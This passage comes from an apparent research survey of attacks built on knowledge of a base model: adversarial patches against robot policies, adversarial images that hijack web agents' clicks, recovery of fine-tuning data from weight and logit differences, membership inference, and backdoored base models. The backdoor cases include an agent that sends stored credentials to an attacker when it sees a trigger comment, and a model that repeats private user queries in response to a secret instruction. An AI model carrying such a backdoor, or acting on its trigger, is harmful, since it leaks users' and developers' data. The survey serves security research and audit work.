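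The comparison between π0.5 and PaliGemma is missing. *VLA-Trace* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the CKA similarity of the same layer at two stages of training, averaged over the layers. Researchers would also need to check cosine similarity, since CKA is unaffected by rotations.

The smoothing explanation also has a problem, because the patch corrupts all ten refinement steps, each of which takes the observation o as input. If the patch adds the same error e to v at each step, the final movement is wrong by 10 × e/10 = e, with no smoothing. This calculation ignores how v responds to changes in A, which could correct or amplify the error.

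In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested how iterative refinement responds to a disturbance by letting a patch affect one early step and using clean images for the rest. The error shrank at first but then grew about threefold. A patch they optimised with full access to π0.5 made it fail 99.3% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 6.5% for a random patch. Iterative refinement is therefore not a general protection, although a disturbance that isn't aimed at the refinement process might still fade.

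Another of Tae and Lee's results suggests that Pang and colleagues' attack might have failed even without drift. Tae and Lee tried an existing attack on visual representations, which broke only 1.5% of π0.5's tasks. They apparently calculated it on the policy's own copy of PaliGemma, so drift could not have weakened it. Pang and colleagues' attack also works by disturbing visual representations and may have failed for the same reason, though it is unclear what that reason is.

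A simpler explanation may be that π0.5 is hard to distract, since random noise lowered its success rate by only two points, compared with almost twenty for OpenVLA. The PaliGemma patches may also have been weak from the start, because they did little better than noise on either policy Pang and colleagues tested. The most effective patch against π0.5 in their comparison came from an older method, run on OpenVLA with full access to that policy. It reduced success to 82.9%, so a patch made on a different robot policy worked better than those made on PaliGemma, the model π0.5 was built from.

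Liu and colleagues' patch also worked well against π0, which preceded π0.5 and also uses flow matching. It cut the success rate from 93% to about 24%, while a random patch cut it to 76%. But patches seem to transfer poorly to π0.5. A patch that Tae and Lee optimised on π0 caused only 8.9% of tasks to fail on π0.5, while one optimised on π0.5 caused 24.7% to fail on π0.

π0.5 may allow a cleaner test, because its developers trained it to predict movements both as tokens and by flow matching. Researchers could show it the same patched images and compare the two outputs. If only the token output went wrong, that would favour smoothing as the explanation. If neither did, the cause would more likely be the representations or the patch.

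### From the simulator to a physical robot

Pang and colleagues pasted their patch directly into the image, which is easier for an attacker than sticking it to a table. The colours were exact, and the patch stayed in one place in the picture throughout an attempt. A real sticker's colours would vary with the printer and the lighting. It would also be hidden whenever the robot's arm passed in front of it, and a wrist-mounted camera would view it from changing angles as the arm moved. The researchers allowed for some of this by rotating, distorting and brightening the patch during optimisation, but that only approximates a real scene.

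Still images of real robot scenes can't settle the question either. They can show that a patch changes the movement a policy would choose at one moment, but the robot's next image depends on what it has just done. A robot that reaches slightly too far left may correct itself, or it may knock the object over and never recover. Pang and colleagues' measurements show how little a single movement reveals about whether the robot will complete its task. On one group of tasks, the similarity between OpenVLA's normal and disturbed movements was 0.48 with the optimised patch and 0.52 with random noise, yet the success rate was 39.0% with the patch and 66.2% with the noise.

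Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a robot that stops moving gets the same result as one that would have hit somebody's hand. Physical robots may have force limits, emergency stops and people watching them, none of which the simulated tasks include. Policies fine-tuned for a few simulated scenes may also be unusually fragile, as OpenVLA's reaction to a plain grey square suggests. A policy trained in cluttered kitchens might be unaffected by the square, or it might fail more often for reasons the simulator doesn't reproduce.

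Liu and colleagues moved closer to physical conditions by rendering their patch as an object in the simulated scene, so that nearer objects hid it and each camera showed it from the correct angle. They also report that printed copies disrupted a real robot, though they leave the measurements to a supplement. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports lower task success on real robots, using patches prepared from only the opening part of a robot's run. Physical patches therefore appear feasible, but neither study prepared its patch on an ancestor alone, so that attack still needs a physical test.

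### Web agents

A web agent receives a browser screenshot and a list of labelled elements, such as the products on a shopping page, and outputs a command to click one of them. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a single picture on the page, such as a seller's product photo. The attacker alters the picture slightly so that the agent clicks on that product instead of the one that best fits the user's request.

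The label for the attacker's product can change whenever the page loads, so Han and colleagues optimised the picture over many arrangements of the page. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's product. They tested only tasks in which the agent had chosen something else when the picture was unaltered, so every success was a changed decision. When the attacker had full access to the agent's own model, the attack worked 91.9% of the time on average.

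They then prepared pictures on one model and tried them on agents that used another.

| Prepared on | Tried on | Relation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | same lineage | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | same lineage | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | same lineage | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | same lineage | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | same lineage | 82.0% |
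| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | same lineage | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | different architecture | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | different architecture | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | different architecture | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | different architecture | 4.5% |

The gap is wide, and weak source models can't explain it, because LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3 Vision are sources in both groups. But Han and colleagues use "lineage" loosely, to cover upgrades and close variants that largely share vision encoders and image preprocessing, as well as fine-tuned versions. A high success rate in the table therefore doesn't always mean that an attack on a parent model worked on its child. The pair closest to that case, CogVLM and CogAgent (a version of CogVLM adapted to operate screens), has the highest rate.

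The altered pictures made the attacker's intended command more probable even when the target had a different architecture from the model used to prepare them. Han and colleagues measured the command's negative log-likelihood, which falls as the command becomes more probable. For pictures prepared on LLaVA-1.5 and tested on OpenFlamingo, it fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If these are averages per token, as in the paper's training objective, the typical probability of a token in the command rose from about 27% to 68%. This increase was often not enough to change the click. For pictures prepared on MiniCPM-o and tested on MiniCPM-V 2.5, the same calculation gives a rise from 29% to 89%.

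These results look much better for the attacker than the earlier failures to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, probably in part because getting a model to pick one product from a short list is a much narrower goal.

The agents browsed real websites, but Han and colleagues swapped the picture inside their own browser to avoid affecting real users, so the altered files never passed through a site's upload process, which might resize or compress them. An attacker would also need to know the lineage of the agent's model, which the agent's operator could try to conceal.

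### Attacks prepared on CLIP

The idea of attacking many kinds of vision system through one public model predates these agents. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it to match images with their captions, and developers have since built its vision encoder into systems for many other tasks. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, March 2024) used CLIP encoders to create altered images and tested them on more than 20 of these systems.

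Their method resembles Arakelyan and colleagues' later backbone attack, but it treats each small region of the image separately. It minimises

Σ cos(f, f′),

where f and f′ are the representations of a region before and after the alteration, and the sum runs over all regions and all layers. No pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker doesn't have to know what task the target performs.

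Performance fell most in systems that have to interpret every part of an image. The score of one model that outlines objects fell from 54.1 to 6.1. Under the strongest version of the attack, object detectors kept on average 29% of their normal performance on categories they had been trained to detect and 14% on other categories. Hu and colleagues suggest that detectors rely more on what CLIP originally learned when detecting categories they weren't trained on. A standard quality score for captions by LLaVA, an open vision-language model, fell from 106.9 to 57.0.

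Question answering was less affected, and the two models tested kept an average of 67% of their normal accuracy. Hu and colleagues think such models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. If so, some of the remaining accuracy came from answers that didn't depend on the picture.

Inherited weights don't explain all the results. None of the captioning and question-answering systems used the same encoder as the attacker, and two of the outlining models were more vulnerable to attacks from a CLIP encoder with a different architecture than from one that shared their architecture. Encoders trained to classify images were much less useful to the attacker than CLIP encoders with the same architecture. Similar pretraining methods may therefore be enough for some attacks to transfer, even when the attacker's encoder has different weights from the target's.

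Later experiments have extended this type of attack to image search, depth estimation and, with Pang and colleagues' patches, robots. They have also found tighter limits on which models it transfers to. PaliGemma and Prismatic both use encoders based on SigLIP, another image-text model, yet patches made using PaliGemma affected OpenVLA no more than random noise did. This may be because a patch covers only 5% of the image, whereas Hu and colleagues could alter all of it.

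## Experiments on recovering the training data from a known base model

A company that fine-tunes a public model may never publish the data it used. But anyone who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can compare them, and any differences came from the fine-tuning.

In the simplest kind of training, a program takes a few examples, calculates the gradient (the direction in weight space that would increase the model's error on them fastest) and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ_f for the final ones, then after T steps

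θ_f − θ₀ = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where g_t is the gradient on the examples in step t and η is the step size. The difference is therefore a sum of contributions from the training data. An attacker can't simply undo the sum, because many different datasets could add up to the same total.

The outputs carry a trace as well. Suppose the bank fine-tuned its chatbot on conversations with customers who had missed loan payments. An outsider gives both models the opening "The meeting was about" and compares the probabilities of the next word. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

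| Next word | Base model | Chatbot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30% | 29% | 0.97 |
| money | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| arrears | 0.002% | 0.08% | 40 |
| instalments | 0.003% | 0.06% | 20 |

Both "arrears" and "instalments" are still improbable, so someone could chat with the bot about other things for hours without noticing anything. The ratios immediately reveal the subject, but not who the customers were or what they wrote.

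Researchers use "recovering training data" to describe several results that differ greatly in potential harm. An attacker might learn only the topic of the data, find substitute data that would train a similar model, or obtain the actual records.

### Searching for equivalent data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The attacker also knows the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the number of training steps, but has none of the training data. Many developers of open-weight models leave outsiders in roughly this position.

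Their method, SELECT, doesn't write any text. It searches a public collection for documents that would have changed the base model in the same way as the real data:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every document in the collection.
2. The program calculates each document's gradient at several blends of the base and final weights, which stand in for the missing stages of training. To save computation, it uses only the last layer and compresses the result.
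3. The program picks documents one at a time, so that their combined push on the weights points from θ₀ towards θ_f.

The score for a single document x with error ℓ is −∇ℓ(x; θ₀)·(θ_f − θ₀), which measures how much training on x would push the weights from θ₀ towards θ_f. The highest-scoring documents tend to resemble one another, which makes them a poor training set, so SELECT uses the running total. However, the formula in the paper is a plain sum of the scores, which the top-scoring documents would always maximise, so the program presumably compares directions in some way that the formula omits.

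Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples from each of several classification datasets. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new model on those passages, and tested it on the original task.

| Data for the new model | AG News (4 topics) | DBPedia (14 categories) | IMDB (good or bad reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
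| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Highest individual scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The real data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

Random passages do fairly well on news topics because the fine-tuned model labeled them, and those labels alone convey much of what the model learned. SELECT closed 64% of the remaining gap on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB.

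Morris and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned to continue web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, random documents gave 3.31, SELECT gave 2.30 and the real data gave 2.01. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT gave 2.61, only slightly better than the 2.63 from taking the documents that the model predicted best.

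The chosen documents were hardly more like the real ones than random documents were. In the Llama tests, the measured distance in meaning from the real documents was 1.329 for SELECT's choices and 1.331 for random ones. On AG News, it fell from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, it fell to 0.685 when the researchers replaced all the chosen documents with real ones. SELECT therefore finds substitutes for the real training data, which could help a competitor copy a model but would not reveal what a particular customer wrote.

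When Morris and colleagues mixed the real records into the public collection, the results improved as the real records' share rose from about 10% to 90%. They suggest that an attacker may be able to locate leaked data this way. But random choice would also pick more real records as their share rose, so the improvement alone doesn't show that SELECT distinguishes them from the rest.

The attacker needs a suitable collection, since film reviews gave only 36.3% accuracy on AG News and 11.3% on DBPedia. Knowing the optimiser seems less important. The researchers tried three optimisers for the original model and the new one, and SELECT beat random choice in every combination.

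### Estimating the mix of subjects

*W2T* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict properties of a LoRA adapter's training data, such as facial features or bird traits, from the adapter's weights alone. An attacker could try this on an adapter posted online, but would first need a supply of other adapters with known training data to train the classifier.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several categories. Their attacker has both sets of weights, a list of the categories and some sample texts from each. Like SELECT, WARP blends the base and final weights to imitate the stages of training. At each blend θ, it scores a sample text by

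−g·v / ‖v‖, with v = θ_f − θ,

where g is the text's gradient. The score measures how strongly training on that text would push the model towards its final weights. Categories that made up more of the data should score higher on average. WARP converts the averages into shares either with a fixed formula or with a small network that has learned from models with known mixes.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, with 40 different mixes for each of four datasets. The table shows the average error in a category's share, in percentage points.

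| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Compare the two models' errors on each sample text | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The paper overstates these results. It describes the fixed formula as better than every baseline, but the simple comparison of errors beat it on BERT. It also claims that the trained network cut the best baseline's error by 35% and 30%, but the table's figures give 27% and 26%. For each model, the simple comparison was more accurate than the trained network on two of the four datasets.

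The "subjects" were also only the labels within one dataset, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. Estimating how much of a large model's training data was computer code or medical text may be harder or easier, and Huang and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

### Finding the topic from output probabilities

An outsider can often find the topic of the fine-tuning without looking at the weights. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in the bank example systematic. Their method runs the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and lists, at each position, the tokens whose logits rose most. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and in any one context, ranking tokens by the rise in logit gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of probabilities. The method then counts how often each token makes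 the list, because words connected with the fine-tuning recur across contexts while accidental increases vary.

Kocher and colleagues tried a version that also groups tokens that tend to rise together. On a model fine-tuned on false claims about both cake baking and comments in computer code, one group included "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", and another included "Script" and "Code". A third was mostly word fragments in capitals, which matched the style of the headings in the training documents.

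A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Colour words appeared with Spanish and other non-English text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

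These matches are easier to see for someone who already has the list of beliefs. An auditor who found "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model believed about it, and a token such as "Tech" is almost no help.

Diff Mining can also mislead someone about the training data, because it recovers what the model learned, which is usually but not always what the data were about. One model was trained only on sequences of numbers but picked up a preference for cats from them, through a process called subliminal learning. "Cats" and "kitten" were among the most frequent tokens in its Diff Mining results, although the training data never mentioned an animal.

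An earlier method compares the two models' representations, so it needs access to both models' internals. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the models' representations of the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's representations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these clues identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

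Minder and colleagues warn that their models carried unusually readable traces of their training data, because each was trained on a narrow set of similar documents. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces. Diff Mining was less affected in a similar test, even with two parts of unrelated text to one part of baking documents, but that test used only variants of a single small model. A model that a company trains on a wide range of material may carry much fainter traces than any of these models.

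### Recovering planted facts

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered specific names and numbers from output probabilities. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, has the fine-tuned model continue an almost empty text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. At each step, it chooses the next token using the score

(1 + β) log p_derived − β log p_base,

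which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. Suppose fine-tuning raised one word from 1% to 5% while another stayed at 20%. With β = 1, their relative weights become 5²/1 = 25 and 20²/20 = 20, so the newly favoured word overtakes the common one.

To avoid gibberish, the method ignores tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns very low probability. It would therefore probably skip "arrears" in the bank example, whereas Diff Mining would count it. On the largest model tested, the strictest version of this filter made the method fail almost completely.

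The researchers tested their method on 20 combinations of five sets of invented facts and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI model summarised the generated text, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required two to four specific facts, and a 5 required at least five. Their method averaged 4 or higher on 16 of the 20 combinations, while Minder and colleagues' method averaged 2.42. For example, the researchers' method recovered a drug's name from one model, along with a false claim that a committee had approved the drug by 12 votes to 0 and a made-up 37% benefit.

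The experiments also recovered a name that nobody had planted deliberately. A "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in the generated texts as an expert on cakes, medicine, software, politics and Roman concrete, evidently because the Claude model that wrote the training documents had reused this fictional name across unrelated subjects. In four of the five training sets, the name was in 25% to 56% of the documents. In the baking set, it was in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts, so how often something appears in the output is an unreliable guide to how often it appeared in the data.

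Brzozowski and colleagues use "verbatim" to describe the recovery of names, numbers and other details, not whole passages. These details also appeared many times in the training data. Another invented scientist, Marina Castelletti, was in 98.9% of the documents about Roman concrete, whereas a bank customer's complaint might appear once among 50,000 conversations. The grading also allowed minor invented details, which an outsider without the answers couldn't tell from the real ones.

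### Individual records

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the fine-tuning records themselves. Their attacker knows all or part of one half of a record, such as a patient's question, and wants the other half, such as the doctor's answer. Giving the model the known half often failed because one wrong word early in the answer made the rest wrong too. Their method finds points where the answer could have continued differently, compares the fine-tuned model's continuations with a base model's, and keeps the continuation that looks more like the product of fine-tuning.

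The method improved reconstruction by about 10% on average over asking the model directly, and by 5.7% over an earlier method. The score measures how similar the recovered text is to the original, so a higher score doesn't mean that the attacker recovered any record exactly. Of these experiments, this one still comes closest to recovering actual records, but the attacker must already have part of each one.

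Membership inference, such as the log-probability test on the bank's chatbot, is easier because the attacker already has the complete record. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen membership inference attacks on models adapted with LoRA, which earlier work had reported to be safe from such attacks.

Ran and colleagues scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5. Against Llama-2, the best results were 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for chat conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. Using the base model for comparison consistently strengthened the attacks and worked better than using other reference models. The experiments assumed an unmodified official base model, but an attacker who had tampered with it beforehand could increase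 the leakage.

An attack with an AUC of 0.775 performs well above chance, but its result would be weak evidence that any one person's record was in the training data. AUC is also an average, so an attack with a modest score might still identify a few records with near certainty. A better measure of that danger is the share of training records an attack can find while wrongly flagging very few records from outside the training data.

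### Pretraining data and differential privacy

In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2024) used that measure to study a different leak. Their attacker can query only the derived model and tries to determine whether a record was in the base model's training data.

Some developers fine-tune with differential privacy, which limits mathematically how much a model can reveal about any one record. Training usually achieves this by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. Let M be the training process, X and X′ two datasets that differ in one record, and E any set of models that training might produce. The guarantee is that

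Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of records outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 0.17% of training records, which is barely better than guessing.

Abascal and colleagues pretrained 129 small image models on random halves of CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned only the last layer of each on another task. They targeted all but one of the models in turn, each time using the other 128 to learn how a picture's presence in the pretraining data affects the final model's confidence in every label. In a similar test with other images, pretraining on a picture of a dugong made the final model more confident that the picture showed an elephant or a platypus, even though "dugong" was no longer a possible answer.

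When the new task was to sort the same kind of pictures into broader categories, the attack identified 5.7% of the pretraining pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 0.5 reduced this only to 3.3%. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which covered only the fine-tuning data.

A record that appears in both datasets is the more worrying case. Abascal and colleagues also put about 1,000 of the pretraining pictures into the private fine-tuning data. The attack found 2.5% of them at ε = 0.5, about 15 times the limit that would apply if the whole training process had been private. If a person's record in the bank's data was already in the base model's training data, that person might therefore get much less protection than the bank's stated ε suggests.

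If the base model is public, the attacker would do better to query it directly, since direct queries identified 15.6% of the pictures in the same experiments. Attacking the derived model matters more when the base is private. That attack also requires a good deal of information, including samples of both kinds of data, the architecture and the training method. On a language model with 283 million parameters that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, a simpler version identified 3.4% of pretraining passages at the same false alarm rate.

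### What a closed service gives away

Most of these methods need more than an ordinary chat website provides.

| Method | Access to the derived model | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | weights | equivalent data |
| Huang and colleagues | weights | shares of known categories |
| Minder and colleagues | representations | topic |
| Kocher and colleagues | logits for all tokens | topic |
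| Brzozowski and colleagues | logits for all tokens | topic and often-repeated facts |
| Li and colleagues | text and logits of generated tokens | text resembling partly known records |
| Ran and colleagues | weights | membership in the fine-tuning data |
| Abascal and colleagues | confidence in every label | membership in the pretraining data |

Some programming interfaces provide probabilities, but two of the studies disagree about how useful these are. Li and colleagues checked 14 providers and found that all but one offered token probabilities or planned to. Ran and colleagues write that current interfaces don't provide what membership inference needs. Both could be right, because a service may report probabilities for the words its model generates but not for text the attacker supplies.

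A list of only the few most probable tokens wouldn't include "arrears", which has a probability of 0.08%. An outsider could instead request the next word many times and count how often "arrears" appears, but it would appear only about once in 1,250 tries, and the service's chat formatting might make it even rarer.

Auditors can use the same methods more easily, because a developer can give them access to both models without handing over the data. They already use membership inference to measure privacy leaks, and Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in any audit. Comparing the two models could also help check a developer's description of its training data, where the law requires one. An auditor would still have to follow up each clue. For example, an auditor who relied on the tokens from the cat-loving model would have searched for documents about cats when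 no such documents existed.

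## Experiments with poisoned pretrained models and poisoned training data

Most of the attackers described so far left the base model unchanged. An attacker who acts before the developer starts training can alter the base model or the developer's training data.

### Why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

The bank's 50,000 conversations almost certainly don't contain the phrase that triggers a planted backdoor, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly penalise the misbehaviour. It can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because it changes weights that the backdoor uses.

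Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used a first-order approximation to work out when this happens. Let L_b be the model's error in producing the planted behaviour, so a low L_b means that the backdoor works well. One small step of clean training changes it as follows:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b·g_c).

Here η is the step size, g_b is the gradient of L_b, and g_c is the gradient on the clean examples. If the gradients are at right angles, the step doesn't change the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the backdoor weakens, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts strong and its gradient doesn't oppose the clean one. Zhan and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant, and both were associated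 with better survival.

The main experiment used AI agents that fix software bugs. A certain comment in a code file made the agent send stored credentials to the attacker. The simulated developer fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for solving tasks. The attacker knew the type of task and the software framework around the agent but had none of the developer's data.

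Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. The researchers also made a hardened version by training the backdoored model further before release, to improve both factors in the formula.

| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion parameters | hardened | 21% | 22% |
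| 7 billion parameters | ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters | hardened | 37% | 36% |

The backdoor weakened mostly during fine-tuning and hardly at all during reinforcement learning. In the largest model, the ordinary backdoor's success rate even rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning when the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work. But each rate comes from only 100 tests, so the rise could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim that it is reproducible.

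The results for the largest model may also matter less in practice than they seem to. The clean version solved 33.7% of the benchmark tasks, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%, and the developer's training didn't restore the lost ability. A developer who compared the two would be unlikely to choose the tampered one. The 7-billion-parameter model is a more convincing case, because its clean version solved none of the tasks, so the tampered copies looked like improvements. After all the training, the versions with the ordinary and hardened backdoors both solved 9%.

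How well a backdoor survives also depends on how the developer trains the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to last that still worked 99% to 100% of the time after further fine-tuning on different tasks. In one exception, the researchers retrained all of a small Qwen model's weights without data from its earlier task. The backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the earlier task fell to about 81%. When they mixed in clean data from that task, as developers do to stop a model from forgetting what it already does well, accuracy recovered to about 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%.

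Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model backdoored to leak its hidden instructions still leaked them about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task. Its accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

### Base models altered to leak the fine-tuning data

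A tampered base model can also leak the developer's data while otherwise behaving normally. Two papers from April 2024, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, independently introduced this idea.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made membership inference easier by having the attacker tamper with the base model before releasing it. For image models, the attacker trains the model to have abnormally high errors on the records of interest, such as customers' details. Fine-tuning then sharply lowers the errors only for those in the fine-tuning data. For language models, the attacker instead trains for abnormally low errors by making the model memorise the records. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records it includes, while the model starts to forget the others.

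The table shows the share of training records that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the other records.

| Model and data | Clean base | Tampered base |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 pictures | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Language model, made-up personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Language model, ai4Privacy personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Language model, MIMIC-IV hospital data | 2.4% | 93.3% |

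The tampering barely affected the models' usefulness. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the tampered CLIP model was 74.8% accurate and the clean one 75.0%. However, the main language-model experiments included each personal record ten times in the fine-tuning data, and a record that appeared only once would probably be harder to detect. The attacker also needs confidence scores or probabilities from the finished model.

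In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) recovered training records that the attacker had never seen. Fine-tuning normally mixes the contributions of all the training data in the weights, but the attacker prepares certain weights so that only one example changes them.

They call the prepared part of the network a data trap. In its simplest form, it is a single unit that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

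where x is an input, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. The attacker chooses w and b so that very few inputs make h positive. When such an input does appear in training, one step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg, where g measures how the model's error responds to h. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the training example itself. The same step also switches the unit off, so that later examples can't overwrite the one it has caught.

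The trap usually closes only if the model misclassifies the captured example, which happens with probability of about 1 − 1/C for C classes, or 98% for 50 classes. If the trap stays open, it captures a useless mixture of examples and can damage the rest of the model.

Feng and Tramèr built traps into an image model and the language model BERT and recovered dozens of training examples. The recovered pictures were grey but recognisable, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect. Some traps failed, the altered models lost some accuracy, and the results come from training runs in which the model didn't break down, so the paper's description of success as guaranteed is too strong. The attacker also had to read the final weights. Reconstruction from queries alone worked only on a much simpler network and took fewer than 10,000 queries.

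Membership inference, however, required only queries to the finished model. An attacker interested in one record can prepare a unit that responds only to that record, then check whether the finished model's answer to the record has changed. This test was always correct when the developer trained without added noise.

Feng and Tramèr's attack also affects developers who rely on differential privacy. At ε = 8, the guarantee caps the share of training records an attack can identify at about e⁸, or 2,981, times its false positive rate. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, that is practically no limit. Developers accept such loose settings because ordinary attacks achieve far less than the guarantee allows. In tests on image models with frozen backbones, their attack came close to the maximum. A loose guarantee is therefore unsafe if the developer can't trust whoever supplied the base model.

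### Extracting customers' messages with ordinary queries

A later attack would be better suited to the bank's chatbot, because the attacker only needs to converse with the finished model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained a base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. The attacker releases this model, and a developer fine-tunes it on private conversations. The fine-tuned model then responds to the secret instruction by repeating queries from the developer's data, which the attacker has never seen. In the bank's case, these would be customers' messages.

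Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the most successful case, an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data recovered 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. Knowing how the queries began raised the figure to 94.9%. Typical single attempts were less accurate. On one dataset, the average overlap between the 32-billion-parameter model's output and a real query was 49.2%, compared with 18.7% for a model without the backdoor.

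The attack depends on the developer training the model to predict the users' queries as well as the answers, as some popular training software does. Zhang and colleagues identify this as the reason the model memorises the queries. A developer who trains only on the answers would remove that cause.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a second backdoor can make models derived from the tampered model recognisable when someone queries them, which helps the attacker find the victims.

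These attacks don't all work with LoRA. Wen and colleagues tested LoRA, but Feng and Tramèr studied only full fine-tuning and left LoRA to future work. Researchers have since extended data theft to LoRA in other settings. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers fine-tuning data by tampering with both the base model and the LoRA modules. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) studies federated training, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Its attack works if the participants use LoRA on the rest of the model, but not if they use it on the layer that stores the stolen examples.

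### What the starting weights add to data poisoning

Some attackers can't replace the base model but can slip examples into the training data, for instance by posting them where a developer will collect them. Would it help such an attacker to know which weights the developer starts from?

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) tested data poisoning on image classifiers that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. During training, the classifier predicts labels for the unlabelled pictures and then learns from its own predictions. To make the classifier give one particular picture a wrong label, the attacker adds a series of unlabelled pictures that change gradually from an example of the wrong class into the target picture. The wrong label then spreads along the series, one picture at a time.

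If the attacker knows the starting weights, the series can begin with a picture that is very similar to the target but that the starting model already misclassifies. The wrong label then spreads to the target over a shorter distance, so the attack works sooner. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures.

The demonstrated advantage of this attack over the basic one is mainly speed. Carlini describes it as more effective, but the success rates don't support that. With the same share of poison and no knowledge of the starting weights, the basic attack succeeded in 7 of 8 trials on the same dataset with the most vulnerable training method, and in 67% of trials across all methods and datasets.

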